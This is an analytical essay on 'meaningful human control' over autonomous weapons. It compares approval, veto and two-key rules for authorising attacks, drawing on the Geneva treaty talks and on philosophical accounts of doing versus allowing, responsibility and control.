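# Meaningful human control over lethal weapons: between total authority and the power to stop

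## The demand for human control and the two meanings of "control"

In the debate over autonomous weapons, meaningful human control is the demand that people, and not machines alone, decide on the use of force. Governments, campaigners and lawyers have carried on this debate since the early 2010s and still disagree about how much control is enough. Most of the talks take place in Geneva, among the states that have joined the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty on particular kinds of arms. A group of government experts there finished three years of work in September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) describes the group's final report as much diluted, but a record number of states now support negotiating binding rules.

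### Autonomous weapons and the loop

States have not agreed on a definition of an autonomous weapon. The United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) records that, when the Secretary-General asked for their views, some drew on the working definition of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC): a weapon system that, once someone has activated it, can select and engage (attack) targets with no further human intervention. These weapons differ from others because they select their own targets. When a pilot fires a guided missile at an aircraft, the pilot has picked the target and a computer steers the missile. The Harpy, an Israeli munition, flies a search pattern over a wide area until it detects an enemy radar, then dives into it without anyone having picked that particular radar. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), a paper from the UN's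 disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, lists the Harpy as a weapon already in service that needs no human approval of the specific target.

States disagree about which weapons belong in the category. Several would exclude automatic air and missile defences, on the grounds that these are defensive and follow deterministic rules. This would be a large exception, since Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, counted at least 30 countries that own such defences. States also differ on whether a weapon must use artificial intelligence to qualify, and some object to the word "lethal", arguing that a weapon's effect on people depends on how people use it.

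People usually describe the human role by its place in a "loop", the cycle in which a system finds a target, selects it and fires. The legal scholar Crootof (2016), in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, uses the loop to show how little those who demand such control agree on what it means. She imagines three states that all endorse meaningful human control. State X takes it to require informed human approval of each action the weapon may take, which keeps a person in the loop. State Y accepts an operator who oversees the weapon and can veto its actions, which puts a person on the loop. State Z thinks the original programming provides enough control, so people may be off the loop once the weapon is running.

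State X applies an approval rule, under which a person must order or approve every attack, while State Y applies a veto rule, under which an attack goes ahead unless a person stops it. If the operator does nothing, perhaps because she has lost the radio link or cannot decide, the weapon fires in State Y but not in State X.

All three positions have had defenders. Crootof notes that supporters of a ban favour X's reading because in effect it permits only semi-autonomous weapons. For Z, she cites an observer's account of the 2014 Geneva talks, where an American delegate implied that humans would of course control autonomous weapons, having programmed them. A decade later, *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons* (Holland Michel, 2026) described a similar range of views, from people who want a human hand directly on the trigger to people who would count an engineer's code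 as human control.

Even a person in the loop may control very little. Crootof contrasts a well-trained, informed operator who monitors and approves every action with a poorly trained one who pushes a button whenever a red light goes on. Both formally satisfy a rule requiring human approval, but the second approves without the information, time or attention she would need to judge the action. Crootof adds that she will probably take the blame.

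### Where the phrase came from

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from *Killer Robots* (2013), a short paper in which the British campaigning organisation Article 36 criticised its government's policy. A defence minister, Lord Astor of Hever, had just assured Parliament that the operation of weapon systems "will always be under human control". Yet in a 2011 doctrine note, the Ministry of Defence had considered a drone that finds a target and reports it to a supervisor, and had called it "only a small technical step" to let the drone fire based on its own sensors. The ministry added that this would be "entirely legal", provided the system properly assessed the legal principles.

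Article 36 welcomed the minister's promise and complained that nobody had said what it ruled out. Somebody always sets some parameters of a weapon's mission, so "human control" with no further detail excludes almost nothing. Hence "meaningful", and hence a minimum with three parts:

- **Information.** The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, the reasons why any specific object has come up as a target, the aims of the mission, and the immediate and longer-term effects of the weapon in that setting.
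- **Action.** A human operator must start the attack by a positive action.
- **Accountability.** Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for the outcome.

This minimum requires control over *individual attacks* but does not mention stopping them. Other users of the phrase soon dropped the qualification about individual attacks. By 2014 UNIDIR was warning that people spoke of control over weapon systems, over their "critical functions" (acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets) and over attacks, and that they needed to say which they meant.

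UNIDIR and Horowitz and Scharre trace the phrase to the 2013 paper, while Crootof dates its first influential use to a briefing that Article 36 wrote for the Geneva experts' meeting of May 2014. Both accounts can be right, since many diplomats began using the phrase at that meeting.

Two years later Heather Roff, a political scientist, and Richard Moyes, the managing partner of Article 36, reduced the demand to two premises. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* states first that people broadly regard a machine that applies force without any human control as unacceptable. The second premise is that a human who simply presses "fire" when a computer gives the cue, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise control in any substantive sense. The first premise reports an attitude without arguing for it, while the second is a claim about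 what control is and excludes rubber-stamping. Almost every weapon that anyone argues about lies somewhere between the two cases. Roff and Moyes acknowledge this, saying that the word "meaningful" mainly signals that delegates still have defining to do.

The scope of an attack matters because one human decision has to cover everything within it. "Attack" is a term of art in the law of armed conflict, and Roff and Moyes place it at the tactical level, below the planning of operations and strategy. A general who approves a campaign has therefore not exercised control over the attacks within it. A single attack can still involve several uses of force against several objects, and the law does not specify in practical terms how close together those objects must be or how long the attack may last. Roff and Moyes warn that users of a weapon that can strike scattered objects of one class will be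 tempted to stretch the term. The more a single attack covers, the less the commander knows about any one place where force will land. They would use the demand for human control to resist that stretching, so that a weapon could not move from one attack to the next without a human order.

### Conditions for deciding and conditions for stopping

Others soon wrote lists of their own. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a non-governmental group not to be confused with the Red Cross committee (ICRC), put three minimum conditions to the 2014 meeting (ICRAC 2014). Horowitz and Scharre responded the next year from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They started from three worries they saw behind the demand. When an autonomous weapon hits the wrong target, there may be no one to hold accountable. Machines are not moral agents, so people must remain morally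 responsible for what the weapons do. And a malfunctioning weapon could pick out and strike many wrong targets before anyone intervened.

| ICRAC, 2014 | Concerns | Horowitz and Scharre, 2015 | Concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full awareness of the target area, and the ability to notice and react to changes since planning | Deciding, and in part stopping | Informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons | Deciding |
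| Active thought about the attack, with time to deliberate on the target and the likely harm | Deciding | Enough information to make sure that the action is lawful | Deciding |
| A means to suspend or abort the attack rapidly | Stopping | Design, testing and training that make control of the weapon effective | Neither directly; it supports both |

The lists' requirements for deciding differ mostly in strictness. ICRAC wants "full" awareness. Horowitz and Scharre reply that soldiers have fought without perfect knowledge of the target area since at least the invention of the catapult, and they prefer Article 36's word, "adequate". They give the example of a person in a room who must press a button every time a light bulb goes on. If each press fires a weapon, a human has fired it, but her control is far from meaningful. A fighter pilot who launches a missile at an aircraft beyond visual range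 also depends entirely on information from sensors and computers, but he combines it with what he knows about the weapon, the possible targets and the situation to judge whether to shoot.

Horowitz and Scharre reject outright ICRAC's condition that a human be able to abort an attack. Nobody can call back a thrown rock, and only modern weapons have let commanders redirect or abort a projectile in flight. They think a definition of control that rules out the sling is little help in understanding what autonomy has changed.

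This argument seems right that not every weapon needs an abort button, but it is weaker than it looks against requiring one for autonomous weapons. Whoever throws a rock has already chosen where to aim it, and the rock does not select among the people in its path. Horowitz and Scharre's own account of missile defences supports this distinction. Operators control those systems by setting the rules of engagement, deciding to switch the system on, and watching it in real time so that they can switch it off, rather than by pressing a button for each target. The power to stop a weapon matters more when people make fewer of the decisions.

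Roff and Moyes brought back the power to stop in 2016, but they did not reserve it for people. In their account, a human must initiate the use of the technology while the information behind that choice is still relevant. There should also be some feature for timely intervention, which "another system, process, or human" may supply.

### Checking and commanding

Deciding and stopping correspond roughly to two things English speakers mean by "control". In *Controlling Humans and Machines*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2016) separated them, writing that the effect of control can be "to check or to commandeer". Control as command is total authority, under which the person's decision takes effect and cannot be refused. Control as check is the ability to inspect and stop what something else has started. Smith puts meaningful human control somewhere between the two.

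He had encountered this problem before, in his work on self-driving cars. When a car is said to be under "computer control", an engineer may picture sensors and actuators in a feedback loop, a lawyer may picture a grant of authority like that from a principal to an agent, and a member of the public may picture a runaway car. The engineering body that defined the standard levels of driving automation avoided the general term "control" and listed what the human and the system each do.

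State Y's operator, who watches and can veto, has control as check, even if she never exercises it. Smith notes that the law distinguishes the ability to control from its exercise. But Holland Michel writes that control cannot consist in "having a kill-switch that you'll never touch".

Some writers defend the vagueness. Crootof points out that international law depends on consent, and that states often find it easier to agree on a loose principle first and work out its content later. UNIDIR adds that treaties already forbid "unnecessary suffering" without defining it. Horowitz and Scharre worry that an undefined phrase will become an empty platitude or, worse, lead to bad policy. The defence works better when states disagree about an amount, such as how much information is "adequate", because they are at least disagreeing about the same thing and practice may bring them closer. It works less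 well when one state takes "control" to mean command and another takes it to mean a power to check, because both can sign the same sentence and then build quite different weapons.

Both meanings of "control" developed from a term in medieval accounting. Officials kept a duplicate of a roll of accounts, in Latin a *contrarotulus* or counter-roll, so that one official's record could be checked against another's. Languagehat's blog post *Counter-Roll* reproduces the Oxford English Dictionary's history of the word. The Anglo-Norman verb, from about 1310, meant to check or verify an account, originally against the duplicate. By the late fourteenth century it also covered overseeing and regulating payments. The English verb later came to mean both exercising power over something and holding it back. The dictionary's editors find neither sense established in French until the late nineteenth century,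 and they suggest that French may have borrowed them from English.

On this account, even the power to stop was a late addition to the meaning of "control". A clerk who compared two rolls could discover a false payment, but he had not ordered it and perhaps could not have prevented it. This history explains how one word came to have such different meanings, though it does not determine what diplomats mean by it today.

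French *contrôle* keeps more of the older sense. A *contrôleur* on a French train inspects tickets rather than driving the train. Smith suspected that the matching words in other languages carry subtly different ideas of control, and the French texts give some reason to investigate this. The French version of the UN Secretary-General's report, *Systèmes d'armes létaux autonomes* (2024), uses *contrôle humain* for "human control" and *contrôle humain véritable*, roughly "genuine human control", for "meaningful human control". The French text of the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe uses the same noun with a different adjective, *contrôle humain significatif*, for "meaningful human control".

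The context makes it unlikely that a French-speaking delegate would take the demand as a call for mere inspection. The UN's French text includes among the elements of *contrôle humain* the capacity to exercise judgment, to limit the types of target and to interrupt or deactivate the system, all of which go well beyond reading over a record. The Red Cross committee (ICRC, 2026) uses the noun in the same strong sense when it argues in French that new rules should ensure that this century's conflicts stay *sous contrôle humain*, since it cannot mean that someone should inspect the conflicts.

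## A necessary but not sufficient human decision

Most writers on meaningful human control ask what part a person should play when a machine attacks. Smith instead asked what becomes of human control when a person starts an attack and a machine limits it. He took no position on whether autonomous weapons are unlawful or ought to be. He assumed, without arguing for it, that some idea of meaningful human control would come to matter in the law of armed conflict.

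He began from the fact that machines can prevent killing as well as carry it out. A gun with a smart lock, for example, will not fire for a stranger. If a device can block its own user, she may order an attack that it does not carry out. She has then lost control in the sense of command, which implies total authority, but not in the sense of a check, because she can still stop whatever she could stop before.

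Smith wrote that meaningful human control appears to fall between these extremes. A bare power to check is too little, because a combatant must do more to start a lethal attack than fail to stop it. But her decision to attack "need not be absolute", so meaningful human control doesn't require command. An informed human decision to kill is necessary for killing, though not always sufficient. In theory, a person and an automated system could each hold a veto.

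The lower limit has better support than the upper one. Moral reasons aside, Article 36's original minimum already required a positive human action to start an attack. It left open whether that action must succeed, and Smith read the omission as permission for a machine to refuse. Roff and Moyes lend him some support by letting another system supply the intervention that halts an attack. So does Crootof, who argues that nobody should interpret meaningful human control in a way that weakens existing humanitarian protections. An interpretation that outlawed a device for sparing civilians would weaken them. Smith's claim only permits refusal, so an army in which the commander's order always takes effect also satisfies it.

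### Three rules

Suppose that for each possible target the person can order an attack, refuse it or stay silent, and that the machine can permit the attack or block it. The positions then become three rules:

- **Command.** An attack happens if and only if the person orders it.
- **Veto rule.** An attack happens if the machine proposes it and the person does not refuse.
- **Two-key rule.** An attack happens if and only if the person orders it and the machine does not block it.

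Command and the two-key rule are both approval rules, because neither allows an attack without an order. Under command, the order is also sufficient for an attack. Smith's claim therefore rules out the veto rule but is compatible with the other two.

All three rules give the same result in most situations. If the person refuses, there is no attack, and if the machine proposes a target and the person orders an attack, the attack goes ahead. The rules differ in two situations. When the machine proposes a target and the person stays silent, only the veto rule produces an attack. When the person orders an attack and the machine blocks it, only the command rule does.

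"Between" is therefore a slightly misleading word for Smith's position. The two-key rule permits an attack only where both of the other rules would, so it is the most restrictive of the three. The person's power to bring about an attack does lie in the middle. Under command she can always bring one about, under the two-key rule she can do so if the machine does not object, and under the veto rule she can only let one happen. A delegate who asks for "more human control" could want fewer attacks without an order or fewer orders that a machine can block, and the two aims require different machines.

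### Sharkey's five levels

Noel Sharkey, of the University of Sheffield, chairs ICRAC. In *Staying in the loop* (2016), he explains that he wanted to replace talk of autonomy and semi-autonomy with levels of human supervision. The table follows the version of these levels in his *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018) and adds the matching rule.

| Level | Who does what | Rule | Sharkey's verdict |
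|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A human deliberates about a target before starting any attack | Approval | Ideal |
| 2 | A program lists targets and a human chooses which to attack | Approval | Acceptable if the human really deliberates |
| 3 | A program selects a target and a human must approve the attack | Approval | Unacceptable |
| 4 | A program selects a target and a human has limited time to veto | Veto | Unacceptable |
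| 5 | A program selects a target and attacks without human involvement | None of the three | Unacceptable |

Smith sets the lower limit between levels 3 and 4, while Sharkey sets it one step higher, between levels 2 and 3. At level 3 an operator must approve every attack. Sharkey still rejects this level because he thinks experiments on automation bias show that people in this position stop looking for evidence against the computer's choice. He objects to the quality of the decision, which no rule about who must act can guarantee.

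Sharkey's own line between levels 2 and 3 is hard to maintain for the same reason. He warns that a ranked list of targets may lead operators at level 2 to accept the top item. A hurried operator who always does so is in practice working at level 3. An earlier wording of the scale, in ICIP's *Losing control of our humanity*, had the human at the highest level "engage with" and select a target. By 2018 the human "deliberates", which better describes what Sharkey wants.

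The scale also has no level for a machine that can veto an attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), who reused the scale with small changes in a working paper for ICRAC, arrange the levels by decreasing human control and increasing machine control, as if one could increase only when the other decreased. But if engineers add a machine veto at level 1, the machine has more control over the attack and the human decision is still as necessary as before.

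Amoroso and Tamburrini would use the scale for another purpose. They propose "if-then" rules, in which the "if" part describes the mission, the place and how the weapon performs its task, and the "then" part sets the level of control the law would require. Different missions could then call for different levels. Smith's condition is less flexible because he makes an informed human decision necessary for any killing. The drawbacks of that condition depend on what happens when nobody has time to decide.

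### What silence does

In an invented example, a machine flags 1,000 objects as targets, of which 900 are lawful and 100 are not. One person must review them all, but she reaches only 70% of each group before the chance to attack passes. Of the objects she reviews, she refuses attacks on 80% of the unlawful ones and none of the lawful ones, and she orders or allows attacks on the rest.

She therefore reviews 70 unlawful objects, refuses 56 and lets 14 through. She never gets to the other 30. Under the veto rule, objects she doesn't review are attacked, so there are 44 unlawful attacks in total. Under the approval rule, objects she doesn't review are not attacked, so the total stays at 14. But she also never gets to 270 of the lawful targets, and under the approval rule those are not attacked either.

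| | Unlawful attacks | Lawful targets missed | Unlawful attacks if an independent machine veto blocks half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto rule, 70% reviewed | 44 | 0 | 22 |
| Approval rule, 70% reviewed | 14 | 270 | 7 |
| Either rule, all reviewed | 20 | 0 | 10 |

With full review the two rules give the same result. (The approval rule's total rises from 14 to 20 only because there are more attacks. About 2.2% of them are unlawful in both cases, against 4.7% under the veto rule with partial review.)

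In general, let *u* be the number of unlawful objects, *r* the share that the person reviews, and *d* the share of reviewed unlawful objects that she refuses. The veto rule yields *u*(1 − *rd*) unlawful attacks and the approval rule yields *ur*(1 − *d*), a difference of *u*(1 − *r*). A more skilled reviewer, with a higher *d*, lowers both totals but does not change the difference, which is the number of unlawful objects she does not review.

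A state that is sure its operators will review every target in time loses almost nothing by accepting an approval rule. If it resists the rule because war moves too fast, it concedes that some targets will go unreviewed, and under a veto rule the weapon attacks those targets.

Sometimes the concession is reasonable. In the example, the approval rule prevents 30 unlawful attacks and loses 270 lawful targets, nine for each attack prevented. An army that loses the chance to hit parked supply trucks can try again the next day, but it has no second chance to stop missiles heading for a ship. In the United Nations' transcript of the expert group's final session, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Singapore's delegate says that threats to an air defence system can arrive within seconds, too fast for a person to intervene meaningfully. Crootof similarly says that waiting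 for human approval of every action would be dangerous in cyber defence. These cases are strong reasons not to require approval for each target. They are weaker reasons not to require a human decision at all, if the decision to switch the defence on can count as the order for everything it then shoots down. Whether it can depends on how broad an order may be.

The last column of the table shows what a machine veto might add. Adding this veto to the approval rule gives the two-key rule, which reduces unlawful attacks from 14 to 7. The column assumes that the machine never blocks a lawful attack, which is generous. If it wrongly blocked one in ten lawful attacks, the two-key rule would lose another 63 lawful targets.

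The halving also requires the machine's mistakes to be independent of the person's. Suppose both rely on the same out-of-date map, and the 14 unlawful targets she lets through are clinics that the map still shows as barracks. The machine might block 50 of the 100 unlawful objects, all among the 56 that she refuses anyway. The total would stay at 14, so the machine would prevent no attacks, even though its makers could truthfully report that it catches half of all unlawful targets.

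### What "informed" has to cover

So far the operator has stayed silent when she ran out of time, but she could instead approve the remaining 300 objects unseen. The approval rule then gives the same result as the veto rule, with 44 unlawful attacks and no lawful targets missed. If she approves all 1,000 unseen, there are 100 unlawful attacks, compared with 44 when a careful operator holds only a veto. A human orders every one of these attacks, so rubber-stamping satisfies the approval rule. It also satisfies the two-key rule whenever the machine does not object.

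In Smith's formula, only the word "informed" separates the careful operator from the rubber stamp, and he says little about what it requires. The United States has used the same problem to argue against the word "control". A 2012 Pentagon directive instead requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) quotes an American statement to the Geneva group explaining this choice. The delegation argued that an operator could control every aspect of a weapon and still exercise "little, if any, judgment" if she only pressed a button by reflex to approve the strikes it recommended. It added that automation could be a way to put human judgment into effect. The delegation is right that pressing a button is not enough, but this gives no reason to think that human approval is unnecessary.

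Under Article 36's later list, which Crootof reproduces, an informed person has accurate information about the outcome sought, the technology and the context of use. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a critique of the whole idea of meaningful human control, also considers distance, and argues that it hardly seems meaningful for a person to release a weapon from 4,000 miles away. But distance seems the wrong measure, because an analyst on another continent who has watched a house for two days may know more about it than a gunner five miles away who has only its coordinates.

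Accurate facts on a screen are not enough either. Sharkey draws on the psychologists' distinction between fast, automatic thinking and slow deliberation. When people think automatically, they make a story out of whatever is in view and ignore what is missing. An operator can mistake people loading rakes onto a truck for people loading rifles, or take a man firing a gun for a fighter when a quick look around would have shown the wolf that was after his goats. An operator who approves either attack is sincere and has seen something real, but she needed time and some reason to look further. An "informed" decision therefore requires time and attention as well as data.

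A deeper difficulty is that the three rules treat the person's decision and the machine's as separate inputs. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, a policy brief on military uses of AI, rejects that separation, arguing that agency in such settings emerges from the interaction between the two. Smith himself noticed one form of this: someone who expects a machine to confine an attack to lawful targets may be more willing to order it. In the invented example, if the operator relaxes because the machine veto is there and refuses only 60% of the unlawful objects she reviews, 28 get past her. The machine blocks half of them, leaving 14, the same number as with a careful operator and no machine veto.

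### Whether to keep the word

Smith ended his article doubting that "control" was a useful standard. He thought the phrase could be defined, but worried that engineers, lawyers and the public would still bring other meanings to the word. He also thought it tilted the debate. In his view, people who insist on human control reinforce a myth that individuals are infallible, even as they resist the same myth about technology.

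Smith proposed that anyone who uses the word should first describe the system they have in mind. They should set out the goals, inputs, processes and outputs that a human designer has fixed, and the authority that each person or computer has over whatever the designer left open. The main question is whether the whole system, which for Smith is a modern military committed to the law of war, stays robust when one part fails. Whether that part is a human or a machine is "a secondary question".

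In the invented example, the consequences of a failure depend on which part fails and which rule is in force, and the phrase "under human control" conveys neither. If the radio link fails and the operator falls silent, the weapon attacks nothing under the approval rule but all 1,000 objects under the veto rule. If she instead starts approving everything, an independent machine veto limits the unlawful attacks to 50, where there would otherwise be 100. If the machine veto fails and permits everything, the careful operator still limits them to 14. An error in the shared map is the worst failure, because it defeats both safeguards at once.

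But robustness cannot support the claim Smith started from, that a human decision is necessary. Two independent machines, each able to block the other's attacks, might cope very well with the failure of either one without needing any human decision. People who think a human being must decide to kill will not agree that this requirement is secondary. It seems best to take the intermediate claim as Smith's account of what "meaningful human control" means, and robustness as what he would rather have people discuss.

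His proposal is also harder to carry out when the parts of a weapon system can change roles. In September 2026 the Geneva expert group described a lethal autonomous weapon as a set of arms and other parts that together can find, select and lethally attack a target without an operator intervening. Aurel Sari, in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), points out that in a network of sensors, processors and weapons, circumstances may determine which part finds a target, which validates it and which strikes. In that case, nobody could specify each part's role in advance.

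The same talks bore out Smith's worry about the word. The group's working draft, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), referred to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". At the final session the chair suggested "control and human judgment" instead. According to the United Nations transcript, Israel's delegate welcomed the change because the old order encouraged people to think of continuous human control over a weapon in operation. The British delegate argued that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls a military needs, and that judgment is what must stay human. The ICRC's delegate said the law requires people to control a weapon's *effects* in a particular attack, not necessarily the weapon itself. The group adopted the report, with the new phrase, by consensus. According to another United Nations transcript, Turkey then stated for the record that it does not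 understand the phrase to require constant direct human control.

Supporters of the term can reply that it keeps these governments talking about the same subject. Roff and Moyes valued it as a positive starting point on which many states and campaigners agreed broadly, if not in detail. But the agreement can be very limited. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia's delegate called human control important for compliance with the law but would leave its forms and methods to each state.

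Firlej and Taeihagh offer a better reason for keeping the word. People have argued for years about where automation ends and autonomy begins, and asking about human control shifts the debate to something that rules can specify. They separate direct control, such as an operator's power to override a decision, from indirect control, which is the trust people can place in a system's performance. This is already close to the description Smith asked for, and it keeps the word.

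In *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, Wood (2026) would keep the idea of meaningful human control, whatever diplomats call it. He suspects the Geneva group dropped the term because some states found it too political, and he sees the same concern in the wording that replaced it. He warns that some versions of the demand are bans in disguise, because they rule out any weapon that operates without a person watching. In his broader version, limits that people set beforehand can amount to meaningful control even over a weapon that nobody can recall. The term can still be useful to someone who rejects that version. A government that fielded the two machines with no person involved could pass Smith's test of robustness without mentioning people. To call the result meaningful human control, it would have to argue openly that programming a weapon is enough.

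## Why failing to stop an attack is not deciding on it

Smith's lower limit depends on the familiar distinction between what a person does and what she lets happen. This distinction is harder to apply when the person who fails to stop the attack also switched the weapon on, or when she has watched it approach its target and is content with what she sees.

### Doing and allowing

In *Killing and Letting Die* (1984), the philosopher Philippa Foot counts a person as the agent of a harm if they start the sequence of events that leads to it or keep that sequence going. A person allows the harm if the sequence is already under way and they do not step in, or if they remove something that was holding it back. In Foot's example, rescuers hurrying to save five people may leave a sixth to die because they have no time to stop for him. But if he is lying in the road, they may not drive over him to reach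 the five. One person dies either way, but in the second case the rescuers start the sequence that kills him. Foot thought this mattered because people usually have a stronger right to be free of interference than to receive help.

Suppose a soldier launches a loitering munition in the morning, and at noon it selects a truck as its target. She could call off the strike but doesn't. On Foot's account, she is the agent of the strike because she started the sequence, and her failure to stop it doesn't change that. If she has gone off duty by noon and a colleague who has taken over monitoring fails to call off the strike, he only allows it, because he didn't start the sequence. Foot would judge his inaction more like a failure to rescue.

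Warren Quinn drew the line differently in *Actions, Intentions, and Consequences* (1989), and his version is more awkward for Smith. Quinn asks what a person's most direct contribution to the harm was. She did the harm if that contribution was an action, either her own or that of an object she wanted to act as it did, and she allowed the harm if it was a failure to prevent something. He imagines a train running on automatic control to rescue five people, with a woman in the cab who sees a man trapped on the track ahead. She could brake, but she leaves the controls alone because she wants the train to reach the five. Quinn counts the man's death as something she does by way of the train, even though she has not moved. In another version, she is treating injured passengers further back when she hears about the trapped man, and she stays with them. The train's motion now serves no purpose of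 hers, so she only allows his death.

A weapon under a veto rule is very similar to an automatic train with a brake. If Quinn is right, an operator who watches the weapon approach the truck and doesn't stop it because she wants the truck destroyed has done something to the people inside, while an operator who doesn't stop it because she is busy with another screen has only allowed their deaths. The weapon's behavior and its log will be the same in both cases.

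So the distinction between doing and allowing does not show that silence can never amount to a decision. This seems the right result, since nobody should escape blame for a weapon she armed and watched by saying that she only let it happen. The objection to the veto rule is narrower: an attack can go ahead whether or not anyone has decided on it, because silence is compatible with both. (The law can punish a commander for failing to stop her subordinates' crimes, but there somebody else has committed the crime.)

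Silence can sometimes count as agreement. The philosopher A. John Simmons, writing about whether citizens tacitly consent to their governments, described a chairman who announces a change of meeting time, asks whether anyone objects and waits. If nobody speaks, everyone has agreed to the change. But their silence counts as agreement only because they heard the question, knew that silence would be taken as a yes, and had enough time and an easy way to object. Any of these conditions may be missing for a weapon's operator. If she never saw the target appear on her screen, for example, her silence does not mean she agreed to the attack.

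### Guiding and being able to stop

An example in John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's *Responsibility and Control* (1998) helps show what is missing when the operator isn't looking. Sally, a learner driver, steers a car with dual controls to the right. Her instructor is happy with this, but if she had steered any other way, he would have taken over and turned the car right himself, so she could not have made it go anywhere else. She still guides the car for her own reasons, and seems as responsible for the turn as any other driver.

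Fischer and Ravizza say that Sally has *guidance control* but not *regulative control*. A person has guidance control of an action when it comes from her own reasons-responsive mechanism. The mechanism is the process that leads to the action, such as deliberation or habit. It is reasons-responsive if it lets her recognize reasons in a pattern that others can understand, and if at least some good reason to act differently would lead her to do so. It is her own if she has come to see herself as the source of the actions it produces and as a fair target for praise and blame. Regulative control is the power to do otherwise, to bring about either an outcome or its alternative. Fischer and Ravizza argue that moral responsibility requires only guidance control.

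The instructor is in the opposite position. He can determine whether the car turns right, but Sally is steering unless he intervenes. An operator who can only veto an attack is like the instructor, with a machine in Sally's place. The operator has regulative control, at least over whether this attack goes ahead. But the machine picked out the truck by matching a shape against a library of shapes, and her reasons played no part in that process. Suppose her commander has just told her to leave the village alone until the residents have gone. That is a conclusive reason not to attack, but it doesn't change the software. Unless she acts on it in time, the weapon will strike the truck just as it would have without the order.

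Fischer and Ravizza extend guidance control to omissions, so an operator who studies the target, weighs what she knows and chooses to stay silent can have guidance control of her silence. She is then responsible for it in the same way as for an order. But this control depends on her paying attention, which the veto rule doesn't require. Even her regulative control may be only nominal, since she has no reason to press the button if she doesn't know that an attack is coming.

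Some philosophers reject Fischer and Ravizza's conclusion and hold that nobody is responsible for what she could not have avoided. They will value the veto more highly, because it provides the alternative that they think responsibility requires. It would still be odd for them to say that the alternative is enough. Most people could prevent many things every day, usually without knowing it, and they have not decided on any of them.

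In 2018 Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft, turned guidance control into a test for machines in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They treat the people and the machinery together as one decision-making system and set two conditions:

- **Tracking.** The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of the place where it operates.
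- **Tracing.** It must be possible to trace the outcome back to at least one person in the chain of design and use who understands what the system can do, and who understands that others may rightly hold her to account for its effects.

The tracking condition adapts the demand for responsiveness to reasons, and the tracing condition adapts the demand that the mechanism be someone's own. The weapon that flies on towards the village fails the tracking condition whenever the operator is inattentive, because then no part of the system responds to the commander's reason for waiting. It might still meet the tracing condition because of the officer who chose to deploy it or an engineer who knew its limits. An operator with ten seconds, a button and no training would not meet that condition herself.

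This account gives Smith only partial support. Neither condition requires a human order. A weapon with no operator could satisfy both if its behaviour were sensitive enough to the right reasons and some person understood it well enough to answer for it. A rule requiring human approval would not satisfy them if the person approving did not understand what she was approving. Arguments from responsibility therefore count against relying on a human veto when nobody is paying attention, but they leave open whether a human must order the attack.

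### The claim of the person under attack

Another argument is that the person in the truck is entitled to have a human being choose whether to kill her, even if a machine would choose more accurately. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) defend a careful version of it in *Programmed to Obey*. They grant for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons may come to obey the laws of war at least as well as soldiers do, but they still object to the weapons.

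Their starting point is that the laws of war permit soldiers to attack lawful targets but never oblige them to. They borrow an episode from Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars*, which took it from George Orwell's memoir of the Spanish Civil War. An enemy soldier jumped out of a trench and ran along the parapet in full view, half dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell was entitled to shoot and didn't. He had come to shoot at Fascists, he wrote, and a man holding up his trousers was visibly a fellow creature. (He also admitted that he was a poor shot.)

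Many writers take such stories to show the value of compassion, and then have to explain why they leave out the anger and cruelty that soldiers also bring to war. Shany and Shereshevsky try to avoid this problem by valuing the choice itself, whatever the motive. A person who makes the decision may hold her fire out of pity, principle or "sheer whim", and the person in her sights can hope that she will. They tie this to dignity through the idea that people partly write their own life stories, so nobody's story should be written in advance. They argue that once a weapon applies the rules by itself, the outcome is fixed, and an army may end up using all the force the law allows against every lawful target.

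It is unclear how strong the argument is, despite its obvious appeal. A soldier who can act on a whim can kill as well as spare. A commander who wants restraint can launch fewer weapons or program them to attack a narrower range of targets. Shany and Shereshevsky concede that a large enough reduction in suffering could outweigh their objection, and that a weapon built to hold back where the law permits force would weaken it, though they see few signs that states plan to build one.

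Their definition of human control is a bigger problem for Smith's purposes than these concessions. It covers a person "in, or on" the loop, including an operator who only watches and can intervene. They also say they care about the formal ability to choose, however strong the pressures on the person choosing. A soldier who defers to a computer's recommendation has still chosen to defer. By this standard, having only a veto appears to be enough, and so does approving an attack without scrutiny.

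Yet the Orwell story suggests that they should have asked for more. Orwell spared the man by doing nothing, which under a veto rule would have killed him. To spare him under that rule, Orwell would have had to notice the trousers, change his mind and reach a button before the weapon fired. Under an approval rule, his reluctance alone would have been enough. Anyone who values the chance of a last-minute reprieve has a reason to prefer the approval rule, even if both rules leave the operator formally free to choose.

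### Heller's challenge

Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law in Copenhagen, thinks that all these arguments idealise the human who is supposed to decide. In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), he first argues that autonomous weapons carry out targeting rules that people wrote and do not decide anything themselves. When such a weapon kills, "a human has decided to kill", namely whoever determined which kinds of people and objects it would attack.

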